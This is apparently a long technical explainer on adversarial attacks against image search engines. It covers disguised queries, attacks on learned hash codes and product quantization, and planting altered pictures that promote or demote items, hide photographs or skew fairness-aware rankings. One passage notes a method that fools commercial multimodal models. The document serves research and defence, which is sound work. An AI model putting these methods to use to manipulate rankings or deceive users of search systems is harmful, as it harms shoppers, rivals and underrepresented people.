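Slightly blurring the pictures before shrinking them, only during the optimisation, reduced that loss to 11.9 points. Blurring removes fine detail, so the optimisation has to find a match in coarser patterns, which a change in size disturbs less.

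Blurring helped more on Holidays, a collection of holiday photographs, where it cut the loss at 512 pixels from 17.1 to 4.9 points. On ROxford at 768 pixels, however, the loss rose from 3.7 to 5.3 points. The 11.9-point loss on RParis is still about a quarter of the original score, so image size is a more serious unknown than pooling.

Whitening weakens the attacks mainly when the images are also resized. The attacks were optimised without whitening. At full size, an AlexNet engine with whitening scored 47.5% for the targets and 47.3% for the perturbed carriers. At 768 pixels, the scores were 48.0% and 42.9%, a gap of 5.1 points, compared with 0.8 points without whitening. This is probably because whitening amplifies the directions in which descriptors normally vary little, along with any small mismatch that resizing leaves in those directions.

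### The attack fails on an unseen network

In all of these results, the attacker has the engine's own network. To test the attack without it, Tolias and colleagues optimised carriers to match their targets on AlexNet and ResNet-18 at the same time, then submitted them to an engine that used VGG-16.

| Collection | mAP with the target | mAP with the perturbed carrier |
|---|---|---|
| RParis | 54.0 | 6.6 |
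| ROxford | 38.1 | 3.2 |
| Holidays | 85.7 | 13.1 |
| Copydays | 80.0 | 7.1 |

On RParis, the carriers lost 47.4 points on a third network, compared with only 5.5 on AlexNet and 0.8 on ResNet-18. The optimisation had therefore worked on those two networks, but matching the target on them did not produce a match on the third.

This is a clear failure, but the test was narrow, with two surrogate models and one unseen network. It also lacks the unaltered flower's score as a baseline, so the figures don't show whether the perturbation moved VGG-16's descriptor part of the way to the target or had no useful effect.

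### Why leaving a neighbourhood transfers better than reaching a point

PIRE's perturbations, which only push a query away, did transfer from VGG to a ResNet engine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already found the same contrast in classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*. They used each of five networks to perturb 100 photographs, then tested the results on the other four. The other networks classified 5% to 39% of the photographs correctly when the aim was only to cause a mistake, but gave the attacker's chosen label in 0% to 4% of cases when that was the aim.

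They then looked at how the networks divide up the space around a photograph. The region in which a network still gives the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks, so a perturbation that moves the photograph out of that region on one network tends to do so on the others. But when a perturbation was computed on four networks together, the region of the chosen label lined up well across those four and was much smaller on the fifth. These plots show a single photograph, so they only illustrate the point. More generally, they found that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles, so a small step towards the target on one network brings the picture hardly any closer to it on another.

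The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks should be even greater in image search, because a targeted attacker has to get close to a single point rather than land anywhere in a label's region. VGG-16's descriptor has 512 numbers. If descriptors were spread evenly in all directions, a random one would have an average similarity of 0 to any given point, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.04. Almost any of them would suit an untargeted attacker, who wants a similarity near 0 to the original, but a targeted attacker who needs a similarity of 0.95 to one particular point would practically never get it by luck. Real descriptors cluster, so these numbers are idealised, but they show why a targeted attack can't rely on an unpredictable effect on the unseen network. Hash codes are easier to target because only the signs of the outputs have to match.

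There is also reason to expect that an exact match on one network will not hold on others. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. When they matched a late stage of the network, people could hardly recognise the resulting images, although the network still could. How well other networks recognised a network's images predicted how well people did. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences between pictures that people and other networks respond to. A targeted mismatch attack can exploit the differences one network ignores to reach its match, but those differences would still affect another network's response.

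Using more surrogate models can help. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked four networks at once, with somewhat larger changes to the pictures, and raised the share of pictures that the unseen network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46%. But three of the five networks were closely related, and a chosen label is easier to match than a descriptor. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the failure on VGG-16, but it suggests that two surrogate models were too few to settle the question.

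The same basic method is still in use. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) describes a search for a picture whose features match a target's on several image encoders at once. The changes to the picture must now stay within a fixed limit, and the aim is to fool commercial models that accept both pictures and text.

It is unclear how well a match on the surrogate model predicts success on other models. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) perturbed images to match a text target in CLIP and five other encoders, then measured how strongly an independent classifier detected the target. For standard CLIP, larger gains in similarity were not associated with stronger detection. For adversarially trained encoders, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.51. The targets were texts, so the comparison with image search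 is indirect, but an attacker cannot treat a high score on one model as proof that the attack will work on another.

### How much privacy a disguised query gives

Tolias and colleagues developed the attack for people who want to check, without uploading a private photograph, whether it is circulating online. Google may store pictures uploaded for search for seven days, according to a company help page they quote.

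The failure on VGG-16 severely limits this use. Ordinary users don't have a commercial engine's network, and an image disguised using other networks would probably return useless results. The method is more promising when the operator publishes the network but the user doesn't trust the operator with the picture.

Even when the disguise works, the operator can infer the subject of the search from the results, for example when a picture of a flower returns 20 photographs of one tower. An operator who later obtains the target image could also connect it to the earlier query, because the two have nearly equal descriptors. The disguise does hide the target picture itself, including details that the results don't share, such as a face or a room, which may matter most in a private photograph.

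A malicious attacker could use the same method to alter pictures in the collection instead of the query. Tolias and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it as an open problem.

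## How are learned hash codes attacked?

An attacker can flip one bit of a hash code just by pushing one of the network's outputs across zero. This should be easier than matching a descriptor almost exactly, as the flower-and-tower attack had to do, but it is hard to find out which way to change the pixels.

### Getting a gradient through the sign function

Because the sign function has no useful gradient, attackers replace it with tanh, just as the designers of hashing networks do in training.

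The first attack on deep hashing comes from *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2020), which appeared online in 2018. The attack, called HAG (hash adversary generation), is untargeted and tries to make the perturbed query's code as different as possible from the original code h. In the notation of Bai and colleagues, who adopted its approach, the attacker minimises

(1/K) h · tanh(α f(x′)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

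The factor α, a number between 0 and 1, stretches the tanh curve, which would otherwise often be too flat to give a useful gradient. As Luo and colleagues describe, hashing networks often train with a penalty that pulls each smoothed output towards +1 or −1, and tanh only gets close to those values when its input is large. The slope of the curve is α(1 − tanh²(αf)). For an output of f = 5, the slope is 0.00018 when α = 1 and 0.079 when α = 0.1, about 430 times as large.

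A drawback of a small α is that the attacker also gains by pushing outputs that already have the desired sign, because the middle of the stretched curve is almost a straight line. With α = 0.1, moving such an output from 3 to 5 improves the smoothed value by 0.17. Moving a wrong output from −1 to +1 improves it by 0.20, although only the second move changes the code. With α = 1, the two gains are 0.005 and 1.52.

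The remedy is to start with a small α and raise it. Following HAG, Bai and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, then raised it every 200 steps through 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to 1. Results from their own targeted attack suggest that raising α matters. With 32-bit codes, its t-MAP barely changed between 500 steps (68.30%) and 1,000 steps (68.36%), then rose to 74.11% after 1,500 steps and 77.76% after 2,000. The pattern was similar for three other code lengths. In later work on defended models, *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) also starts with a small α, while *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) gives more weight to bits that have not yet flipped.

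The idea comes from the training of hashing networks. *HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) applies tanh(βz) to the network's output z and starts training with β = 1. It then raises β in stages, each time continuing from the network already trained. As β grows, tanh(βz) approaches the sign function, and ten stages were enough.

When Bai and colleagues tested HAG on ImageNet photographs with 32-bit codes, it lowered the mAP from 62.70% to 4.96%. A perfect attack of this kind would flip every bit, turning h into −h. The distance from −h to any stored code c is K − d(h, c), so the engine would return its whole list in reverse order.

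### Choosing a code to aim at

In Bai and colleagues' deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA), the attacker chooses a label, such as "cat", collects a few images with that label and runs them through the network to get their codes. Aiming for the code of just one of these images would be simplest, but that image may be unusual, with a code far from those of most other cat images.

DHTA instead aims for the code with the smallest total distance to all the collected codes, which Bai and colleagues call the anchor code. It is easy to find. The total distance is the number of disagreements, and the attacker can count these one bit at a time:

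total distance = Σ over bits j of (number of collected codes that differ from h at bit j).

The attacker can choose each bit separately because the choice does not affect the number of disagreements at any other position. If N₊ of the codes have +1 at a given position and N₋ have −1, choosing +1 causes N₋ disagreements and choosing −1 causes N₊. A majority vote at every position therefore gives the smallest possible total number of disagreements, and in a tie either value works.

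If the collected codes are (+, −, +, +), (+, +, −, +) and (−, −, +, +), the vote gives (+, −, +, +).

| Code to aim at | Distance to first code | Distance to second code | Distance to third code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor code (+, −, +, +) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second code (+, +, −, +) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In this example, the anchor code matches the first image's code, but an anchor code can also differ from every image's code. For instance, the codes (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +) give the anchor code (+, +, +), which differs from each of them by one bit.

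The attack then maximises (1/K) h_a · tanh(α f(x′)) within the perturbation budget, where h_a is the anchor code. The proof covers only the distance to the collected codes. It doesn't guarantee that the attacker can reach the anchor code within the budget, or that images with other labels lie further from that code.

In the main ImageNet test, Bai and colleagues perturbed 100 queries, each with a randomly chosen target label. They used a VGG-11 network, a perturbation budget of 0.032, nine target images and 2,000 steps, and scored the first 1,000 results. The table gives the scores in percent.

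| Query | Score | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | t-MAP | 3.80 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| Aimed at one target image | t-MAP | 44.35 | 58.32 | 62.50 | 65.61 |
| Aimed at the anchor code (DHTA) | t-MAP | 63.68 | 77.76 | 82.31 | 82.10 |
| Unaltered | mAP for its own label | 51.02 | 62.70 | 67.80 | 70.11 |

The changes were small. On average they came to about 2 of the 255 steps per pixel value, although the budget allowed 8.

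### How a perturbed query can beat a genuine one

With 32-bit hash codes, searches using photographs altered to pass as another class retrieved that class with a score of 77.76%, while searches using unaltered photographs retrieved their own classes with a score of only 62.70%. This seems odd, since both used the same search engine and image collection.

DHTA's adversarial queries can score higher than genuine ones because some genuine queries show an unusual view or a cluttered scene, and their codes lie at the edge of their class or among the codes of another. The mAP of 62.70% for genuine queries averages over these poor queries and the good ones. DHTA moves every query's code towards the centre of the target class, so each query retrieves images as an unusually typical member of that class would.

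Results from the single-image attack support this explanation. The attack imitates one randomly chosen member of the class, so it should score about as well as a genuine query. It scored 4 to 7 points below the mAP of genuine queries on ImageNet and less than 2 points below on NUS-WIDE. On JHMDB, a collection of short videos, it reached 42.37% with 32-bit codes, compared with 42.46% for genuine queries and 62.04% for DHTA.

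*Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct check because it also lists scores for the anchor code itself. On FLICKR-25K, a collection of 25,000 photographs, the 32-bit anchor codes had a t-MAP of 88.68%. DHTA's perturbed pictures reached 88.35%, so having to pass through the network lowered the score by only 0.33 percentage points. Genuine queries had an mAP of 80.75%. A t-MAP above the mAP of genuine queries therefore means that the attacker picked a good code and reached it.

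The attacker needs few images to find such a code. In Bai and colleagues' tests, three target images were enough to beat genuine queries at every code length. The target class doesn't have to be one the network learned in training. With targets from ten new ImageNet classes, DHTA still had a t-MAP of 54.13% at 32 bits. That is well below the 77.76% for classes from training, but it matters for an attacker who downloads a network without its training data.

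### Training a generator to do the work

DHTA runs a separate optimisation for every picture, which Wang and colleagues found took 5.6 to 10 seconds, depending on the dataset. Their attack, ProS-GAN, does most of its computation in advance by training three networks together.

The first network, PrototypeNet, takes a target label and outputs a "prototype code" and a list of numbers that represents the label. The second, the generator, takes these numbers and an ordinary picture and outputs a perturbed picture. The generator's loss penalises large pixel changes and hash codes far from the prototype code. The third network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed pictures from real ones and to assign each to a category, which pushes the generator to make more realistic pictures. After training, the attacker can perturb each picture with one pass through the generator, without using the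 engine's network.

The next table shows results on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes. Unaltered queries had a t-MAP of 55.67%, which is high because each photograph can have several labels and may already share one with the target. The middle two attacks both use DHTA's anchor code, but the faster one, like the single-step attack, uses a fixed step size and only the gradient's sign.

| Attack | t-MAP | Typical change (of 255) | Seconds per picture |
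|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor code, 1 sign step | 66.78% | 7.9 | 0.020 |
| Anchor code, 100 sign steps | 77.26% | 6.6 | 0.280 |
| DHTA, 2,000 steps | 75.65% | 2.0 | 5.601 |
| ProS-GAN | 78.25% | 4.8 | 0.005 |

ProS-GAN is about 1,100 times as fast as DHTA in this test, but most of the difference comes from DHTA's many small steps. An attacker who accepts a more visible perturbation can get a slightly better score than DHTA in 100 steps, and ProS-GAN is only 56 times as fast as that attack.

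Training ProS-GAN also takes about ten hours, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later measured in *DiffHash*. In that time, DHTA could perturb roughly 6,400 pictures at 5.6 seconds each, and the 100-step version nearly 130,000. The comparison is rough because the timings come from different machines and hashing networks, but the generator clearly suits someone who wants to perturb pictures in bulk or on the fly.

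Much of ProS-GAN's higher t-MAP seems to come from the prototype code. The anchor code is close to the target class but is computed without regard to the other classes. PrototypeNet also learns to keep its code away from images that don't share the target label. Suppose two of three target images have +1 at some position in their hash codes, and so do all three images from another class. The vote that sets the anchor code gives +1. Choosing −1 instead adds one disagreement with the target images but three with the other class, so it separates the two groups better.

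On MS-COCO, a collection with 80 labels, the 32-bit prototype codes themselves had a t-MAP of 71.93%, compared with 64.41% for the anchor codes. The perturbed pictures scored slightly lower than the codes, at 71.65% for ProS-GAN and 63.22% for DHTA. The 7.5-point difference between the codes accounts for most of the 8.4-point difference between the attacks.

### Guiding the attack with a description

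DiffHash uses a written description of the target instead of a label. It changes the picture's latent representation, a compressed version of the picture, instead of its pixels. It does this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by gradually removing noise from a latent representation.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues first have a language model describe a set of images. They train a small network, HashAlignNet, on 5,000 images so that the text of a description leads to the same hash code as the image it describes. The attack then proceeds as follows:

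1. Turn the description of the target image into a code to aim at.
2. Run the diffusion process backwards to find the query's latent representation.
3. Adjust the latent representation over 30 steps so that its code approaches the target code, with extra loss terms to preserve the picture's appearance.
4. Decode the result into an ordinary picture.

The main test used a ResNet-50 hashing network and scored the first 5,000 results. At 32 bits, the t-MAP was as follows.

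| Attack | NUS-WIDE | FLICKR-25K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.70% | 42.82% | 21.69% |
| DHTA | 36.13% | 52.36% | 29.50% |
| ProS-GAN | 74.31% | 60.99% | 55.71% |
| DiffHash | 79.97% | 62.67% | 59.42% |

DiffHash avoids ProS-GAN's ten hours of training, but it takes 19.52 seconds per picture, compared with 0.06 seconds for ProS-GAN on the same machine. DiffHash relies on a network called HashAlignNet, and removing it lowered the t-MAP from 82.10% to 22.16% in one comparison.

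Liu, Zhou and colleagues say that working with latent representations overcomes the sign function's missing gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sign function comes at the end of the calculation whether the attacker changes the image or its latent representation. Their attack also replaces the real hash code with HashAlignNet's output for the changed latent representation, which probably helps supply a usable gradient, as tanh does in DHTA.

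The low scores for DHTA also call for caution. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested it on NUS-WIDE with HashNet codes, it scored 54.17%, below the 61.98% for unaltered queries. Wang and colleagues had found a rise from 55.40% to 73.83% with the same hashing method and code length but a VGG-11 network. An attacker who knows the network shouldn't do worse than unaltered queries, so the comparison may understate what the older attack can do. DiffHash reached only 64.21% in the same test, a gain of about 2 points. Its gain with HashNet on MS-COCO was 29 points, so its success depends heavily on the collection.

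### Attacking product quantization

Product quantization poses a similar problem, because a slight change to a piece of the descriptor usually leaves the choice of list entry unchanged. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, solve it by turning the choice into probabilities. If z is one piece of the descriptor and c_k is entry k in the list, then

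p_k = exp(z · c_k) / Σ exp(z · c_i), where the sum covers every entry i.

These probabilities change smoothly as the picture changes, so they provide a gradient.

Feng and colleagues tried two losses. One lowers the probability of the entry closest to the original query. The other lowers the probabilities of all the entries similar to the original query, with more weight on the most similar ones. Suppose a piece has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to three entries, which gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21. An attack on the first entry alone may only move the piece to the second. Both entries resemble the piece, so they probably resemble each other, and the search results would then hardly change. The broader attack also pushes the piece away from the second entry.

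The experiments used five steps of PGD and let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, so a random ranking would have an mAP of about 10%. Some engines round the codes of both the query and the database images, and others round only those of the database images. The next table gives the mAP in percent for AlexNet with 16-bit codes.

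| Attack | CIFAR-10, query rounded | CIFAR-10, query not rounded | NUS-WIDE, query rounded | NUS-WIDE, query not rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 81.3 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Push the descriptor away, ignore the list | 27.5 | 25.3 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Lower the chosen entry | 13.7 | 10.3 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Lower all suitable entries | 12.3 | 10.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |

The learned list makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, it brings the search close to a random ranking, while the simple push does not. However, five steps is very few, and the simple push might work as well with more. The broader loss adds much less, at most 2.6 points in these tests.

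Feng and colleagues also attacked a more accurate system that learned its network and list together. A rounded query cut its mAP from 87.9% to 11.5%, so higher accuracy did not make it safer. The journal version, *Adversarial Examples Generation for Deep Product Quantization Networks*, extends the method to targeted attacks by averaging over samples.

### Does binarising protect a search engine?

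Binarising discards detail, which sometimes includes small perturbations. If a perturbation lowers an output from 2.0 to 1.6, the bit stays at +1 and the search results do not change. The distance between an output and zero is the bit's margin, and the bit flips only if the perturbation pushes the output towards zero by more than that margin.

A small perturbation can flip the sign of an output of 0.05. Rounding magnifies this perturbation, because a move from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the code as much as a move from 5 to −5. Training penalties that push outputs away from zero reduce the number of bits that flip this easily.

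A gap between groups of codes can preserve the results even when some bits flip. Suppose the correct matches are at most 2 bits from the query and all other images are at least 10 bits away. If t bits flip, the correct matches are at most 2 + t bits away and the others at least 10 − t. The correct matches stay ahead as long as 2 + t is less than 10 − t, which holds for up to three flipped bits.

Random noise usually stays within these limits. In Bai and colleagues' ImageNet test, noise within the attack's budget lowered the mAP for 32-bit codes only from 62.70% to 62.52%. But noise also did little damage to the unrounded descriptors in the PIRE experiments, so binarising can't explain much of this robustness.

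A margin that withstands noise may not withstand an attack, as a rough calculation shows. Let g be the gradient of one output with respect to the pixel values. If each pixel value changes by +ε or −ε at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g. An attacker can instead choose every sign so that the effects add up, which shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

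A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If the entries of g follow a bell curve, the attacker's shift is about 310 times the typical shift from noise. A margin of 1 amply protects an output against noise that moves it by 0.01, but the attacker could move it by about 3.

An attacker flipping 32 bits has to divide the perturbation among them. If the bits' gradients are unrelated, each bit still shifts about 55 times as far as it would under noise. Real networks respond less simply, and the gradients of different bits are often related, so these figures are only a guide. But they make it less surprising that noise lowered the score by 0.18 points, while a HAG perturbation with the same budget lowered it by nearly 58.

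Longer codes don't appear to prevent these attacks. With 64 bits, HAG lowered the ImageNet mAP from 70.11% to 2.34%, and DHTA's t-MAP was higher than with 16 or 32 bits. The attacker has to flip more bits in a longer code, but a longer code also describes the target class more precisely.

The product quantization results test this more directly because they compare the same network with and without rounding the query. Under attack, rounding preserved 2.1 to 3.4 points of mAP on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 1.2 points on NUS-WIDE. In the system that learned its list and network together, it preserved 5 points against the simple push and 2.7 against the broadest attack. These savings are small compared with the total damage. Rounding to binary codes is coarser, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

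Binarising can even help a targeted attacker. With real-valued descriptors, an imperfect match between the perturbed query and the target can change the ranking. With hash codes, once every sign matches, rounding removes any remaining difference and the query has exactly the same code as the target.

Binarising can also make a system look safer than it is. If a tester uses tanh without a small α, the gradient may be so weak that the attack hardly changes the picture, and the mAP stays high. A better attack might still be able to flip the bits. Resistance to an attack is therefore informative only if the attack can get around the flat parts of the curve.

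## What can an attacker gain by altering images in the database?

Database images are harder to attack than queries, because the attacker, such as a seller who perturbs a product photo, has to prepare the image for searches that nobody has made yet. But one successful upload can affect searches for as long as the engine keeps the picture, and the attacker never has to intercept a query. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You To See*, point out that when engines collect online pictures in bulk, attackers can plant adversarial images for users to retrieve.

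### Moving one picture up or down the list

Zhou and colleagues call this a candidate attack. To promote a stored picture c, they choose a set of queries and add up their penalty for wrongly ordered pairs over every query q in the set and every other picture x:

L(c) = Σ_q Σ_x max(0, d(q,c) − d(q,x)).

To demote image c, the attacker swaps the two distances, so that a term reaches zero only when x is at least as close to the query as c is. PGD then alters c over 10 to 30 steps to reduce the sum of these terms.

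They report a picture's rank as a percentage of the list, with 0% at the top and 100% at the bottom. To test promotion, they drew queries at random, so the average picture started at 50%. To test demotion, they used queries that closely resembled the picture, so it started at about 2%. The table gives the average rank after the attack on two collections, MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits) and Stanford Online Products (photographs of items on eBay).

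| Aim | Collection | ε | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | MNIST | 0.1 | 12.7% | 17.4% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Promote | MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Promote | Products | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Promote | Products | 0.06 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Demote | MNIST | 0.3 | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Demote | Products | 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

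Promotion gets harder as the number of queries grows, while demotion hardly changes, probably because of how the queries are chosen. The queries used for demotion all resemble the same picture, so they lie close together, and moving the picture away from one moves it away from all of them. The queries used for promotion are random and lie far apart, so one picture cannot be close to them all. If w queries have descriptors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a picture can have a similarity of at most 1/√w to all of them at once, or about 0.32 for ten queries. The promoted picture then ranks above unrelated pictures, whose similarity is near 0, but below genuine matches, whose similarity is much higher.

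These percentages can make promotion look more useful than it is. In a list of 60,000 pictures, a rank of 2.6% is about place 1,560, which few shoppers would reach. Even a rank that rounds to 0.0% could be anywhere in the first 30 places. Demotion is more practical for a seller who can alter a rival's photo, because the attack only has to push the photo past the first few pages of results.

Zhou and colleagues measured the ranks on the same queries they had used to compute the perturbation, so the table doesn't show what happens with new queries. Suppose a new query lies within distance r of one the attacker prepared for. By the triangle inequality, moving from the old query to the new one can increase the distance to the promoted picture c by at most r and reduce the distance to a rival x by at most r, so c is certain to stay ahead of x if its lead was more than 2r. But the penalty drops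 to zero as soon as c is ahead, so the optimization does little to widen c's lead over its closest rivals. An attacker could require a margin or prepare for more queries, but both make the task harder.

A change of 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 steps, was enough on the product photographs, while the digits needed far larger changes. Zhou and colleagues infer that harder collections are easier to attack and that commercial engines may therefore be especially vulnerable. But the product photographs are also larger and went through a different network, which could account for much of the gap. Their results on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same small format as the MNIST digits, support the inference better. With changes of up to 0.1 and one query, promotion reached 3.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 12.7% on the digits.

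An attacker without access to the search engine's network would do much worse. Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations for the digits on a small network and tried them on ResNet-18. Promotion for a single query moved images only to 31.3% of the way down the ranking, compared with 2.1% on the original network, and demotion moved them to 9.3% instead of 93.9%.

### Promoting a product through the query

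Someone who can intercept queries can promote a product without touching the database. In the query attack, Zhou and colleagues use the same penalties but change the query q instead of the stored picture c, and sum them over a set of chosen pictures. Unlike altering a stored picture, which leaves the others in the same order, altering the query can rearrange the entire list. A shopper who searches with a photograph of a lamp may then see shelves and toasters and realise that something is wrong.

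Zhou and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the genuine results near the top. To demote a set of pictures C, they minimise

L = L_down(C) + ξ · L_up(S),

where S contains the five pictures most relevant to the original query, apart from those in C. The first part pushes the chosen pictures down and the second holds the five genuine results up. The weight ξ sets the balance between them. The next table shows the effect of ξ when the attacker promotes one digit on MNIST.

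| ξ | Rank of the promoted picture | Average rank of the five genuine results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% |

Without the extra term, changing the query works at least as well as changing the stored picture. Zhou and colleagues used ξ = 1 for their main promotion tests, which weakens the attack but still harms the genuine results. A rank of 3.6% among MNIST's 10,000 test pictures is about 360th. The list might still show the right digit, since each digit appears in about 1,000 pictures, but a shopper looking for a particular lamp would probably notice worse results.

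The journal version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), proposes a stronger defence and also replaces the constant weight with one that grows exponentially as the genuine results drop in the ranking. The attacker can then concentrate on the chosen pictures at first and give more weight to the genuine results only when they start to drop.

### Hiding a private photograph

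Demoting your own picture can protect your privacy. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2020), in *Evade Deep Image Retrieval by Stashing Private Images in the Hash Space*, imagine a social network that stores its users' pictures and sells image searches to advertisers and data brokers. A user adds an adversarial perturbation to a personal photograph before uploading it, so that these searches don't find it. The engine returns every picture whose hash code lies within a set Hamming distance of the query's code, so the photograph stays hidden as long as no query's code is that close to its own.

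The untargeted HAG attack moves a picture's code as far as possible from the original. Xiao and colleagues found that this protects the picture well against someone who searches only with pictures from the same category. But it often moves the code into another category. A private photograph of a dog may then turn up in searches for trucks, and a broker who tries every category will find it. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, such a broker usually needed fewer than 100 queries.

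Their own method looks for an empty part of the hash space. It has three steps:

1. Collect pictures that resemble the engine's collection, compute their hash codes and sort the codes into clusters.
2. For each cluster, fit a curve F that estimates how many pictures lie at each distance from the centre.
3. Change the private photograph to minimise the sum of F(d)² over all the clusters, where d is the distance from the photograph's code to each centre.

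Step 3 moves the code away from crowded regions, accounting for how widely each cluster spreads. The choice of curve in step 2 matters because the attack needs a gradient. A tanh curve fitted the counts almost perfectly, but it was so flat far from the centre that the optimisation stalled. A quadratic curve fitted less well but worked better.

Xiao and colleagues measured protection by the expected number of queries a broker needs to retrieve the photograph. If n of the N pictures available as queries retrieve it, a broker who picks at random needs N/n queries on average. Without protection, this average was at most about 10 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and about 100 on ImageNet and the scene collection Places365. With a strict engine that returned only images whose codes were within 6 to 8 bits of the query's 48-bit code, the new method raised the average to 1.1 million on CIFAR-10, 58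 million on Fashion-MNIST, 770,000 on ImageNet and 20,000 on Places365.

The largest of these numbers rest on very few matches. For Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues had at most 60,000 queries and 500 private pictures, or 30 million pairs, so an estimate of 58 million means that almost nothing matched. This is good protection, but the exact number means little. The engine's setting matters more. When it returned codes within 10 to 16 bits, which better balanced finding all the right pictures against avoiding wrong ones, the expected number of queries was roughly 10,000 at most.

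All of this assumes that the user has the engine's network. When Xiao and colleagues computed the perturbations on other networks, they counted a photograph as protected if fewer than 100 of 50,000 query pictures could retrieve it. Between 22% and 60% of perturbed photographs met this standard, compared with 6% to 13% of unperturbed ones. The standard is lenient, because someone choosing query pictures at random would need only about 500 queries to find a photograph that 100 of them can retrieve.

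A platform can still work out what a photograph shows after the perturbation. An ordinary classifier labelled 81.7% of the protected ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 90.8% before the perturbation. Xiao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because functions such as automatic photo sorting keep working. But the platform can also search the labels, which is a weakness for a user who fears profiling.

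### Changing who appears in the results

A seller has to guess what shoppers will search for, but some attacks don't depend on the query. In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) altered photographs of people so that a search engine would misclassify their skin tone. The alterations affect any search that returns those photographs.

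The engine finds photographs relevant to a written query such as "tennis player", then reorders them with a method from the e-commerce company Shopify that is meant to show a balanced mix of people. The method builds the list one picture at a time, weighing each picture's relevance against how much its descriptor differs from those of the pictures already listed. It doesn't label anyone by race or gender, but it relies on descriptors that reflect how people look.

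The attacker in this study can only add pictures to the collection after the search engine has been trained. They don't know the engine's networks, how it reorders results, or what other pictures the collection contains. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained a generator to make perturbations that fool two other programs, which guess race and gender from photographs, and relied on those perturbations to transfer to the engine. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

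They measured the effect by assuming that the first result gets 36% of the user's attention and each later result gets 36% of what remains. They then compared the change in attention for light-skinned men, the largest group in the collection, with the change for whichever group did worst. When the attacker controlled all the relevant pictures, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points for some list lengths. When the attacker controlled only 20% of those pictures, the gap was about 30 points. These figures overstate the gain to light-skinned men, because a gap of 50 points could mean that that group gained 10% while another lost 40%. The relevance of the results changed by at most 0.7%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

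The direction of the attack made little difference. Causing the engine to classify dark-skinned men as light-skinned helped light-skinned men, and so did causing it to classify light-skinned men as dark-skinned. A simplified example shows why. Suppose nine light-skinned and three dark-skinned people match a query, the light-skinned people have higher relevance scores, and a fair list of four should contain three light-skinned people and one dark-skinned person.

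- If the attacker makes three light-skinned people register as dark-skinned, the engine counts six of each and reserves two places for dark-skinned people. The altered photographs have the highest scores in that group, so they take both places.
- If the attacker makes two dark-skinned people register as light-skinned, the engine counts only one dark-skinned person in twelve. A fair share of four places is then a third of a place, and the engine may leave that person out.

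In both cases, the list can end up with no dark-skinned people. The example depends on the majority having higher relevance scores. This is consistent with the experiment, where the attack had the least effect on attention for "person eating pizza", the only one of the three queries for which minority groups scored higher.

The transfer is striking, given how badly the flower-and-tower attack did on an unseen network. This attack probably transfers because it only has to shift one broad feature, not match a particular descriptor. But Ghosh and colleagues tested only three queries, which returned 75 to 131 photographs each, and they didn't try the attack on a deployed engine. They also found no way to use the attack to favour a minority group.

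### When altered pictures enter the training data

The attacks described so far leave the engine's network unchanged, so deleting an altered picture from the index ends the attack. But many operators also train their networks on pictures they collect. An altered picture in the training data can change the network's parameters and therefore the hash codes of other pictures. Deleting the picture afterwards doesn't undo the damage, though the attacker has to wait until the operator trains the network again.

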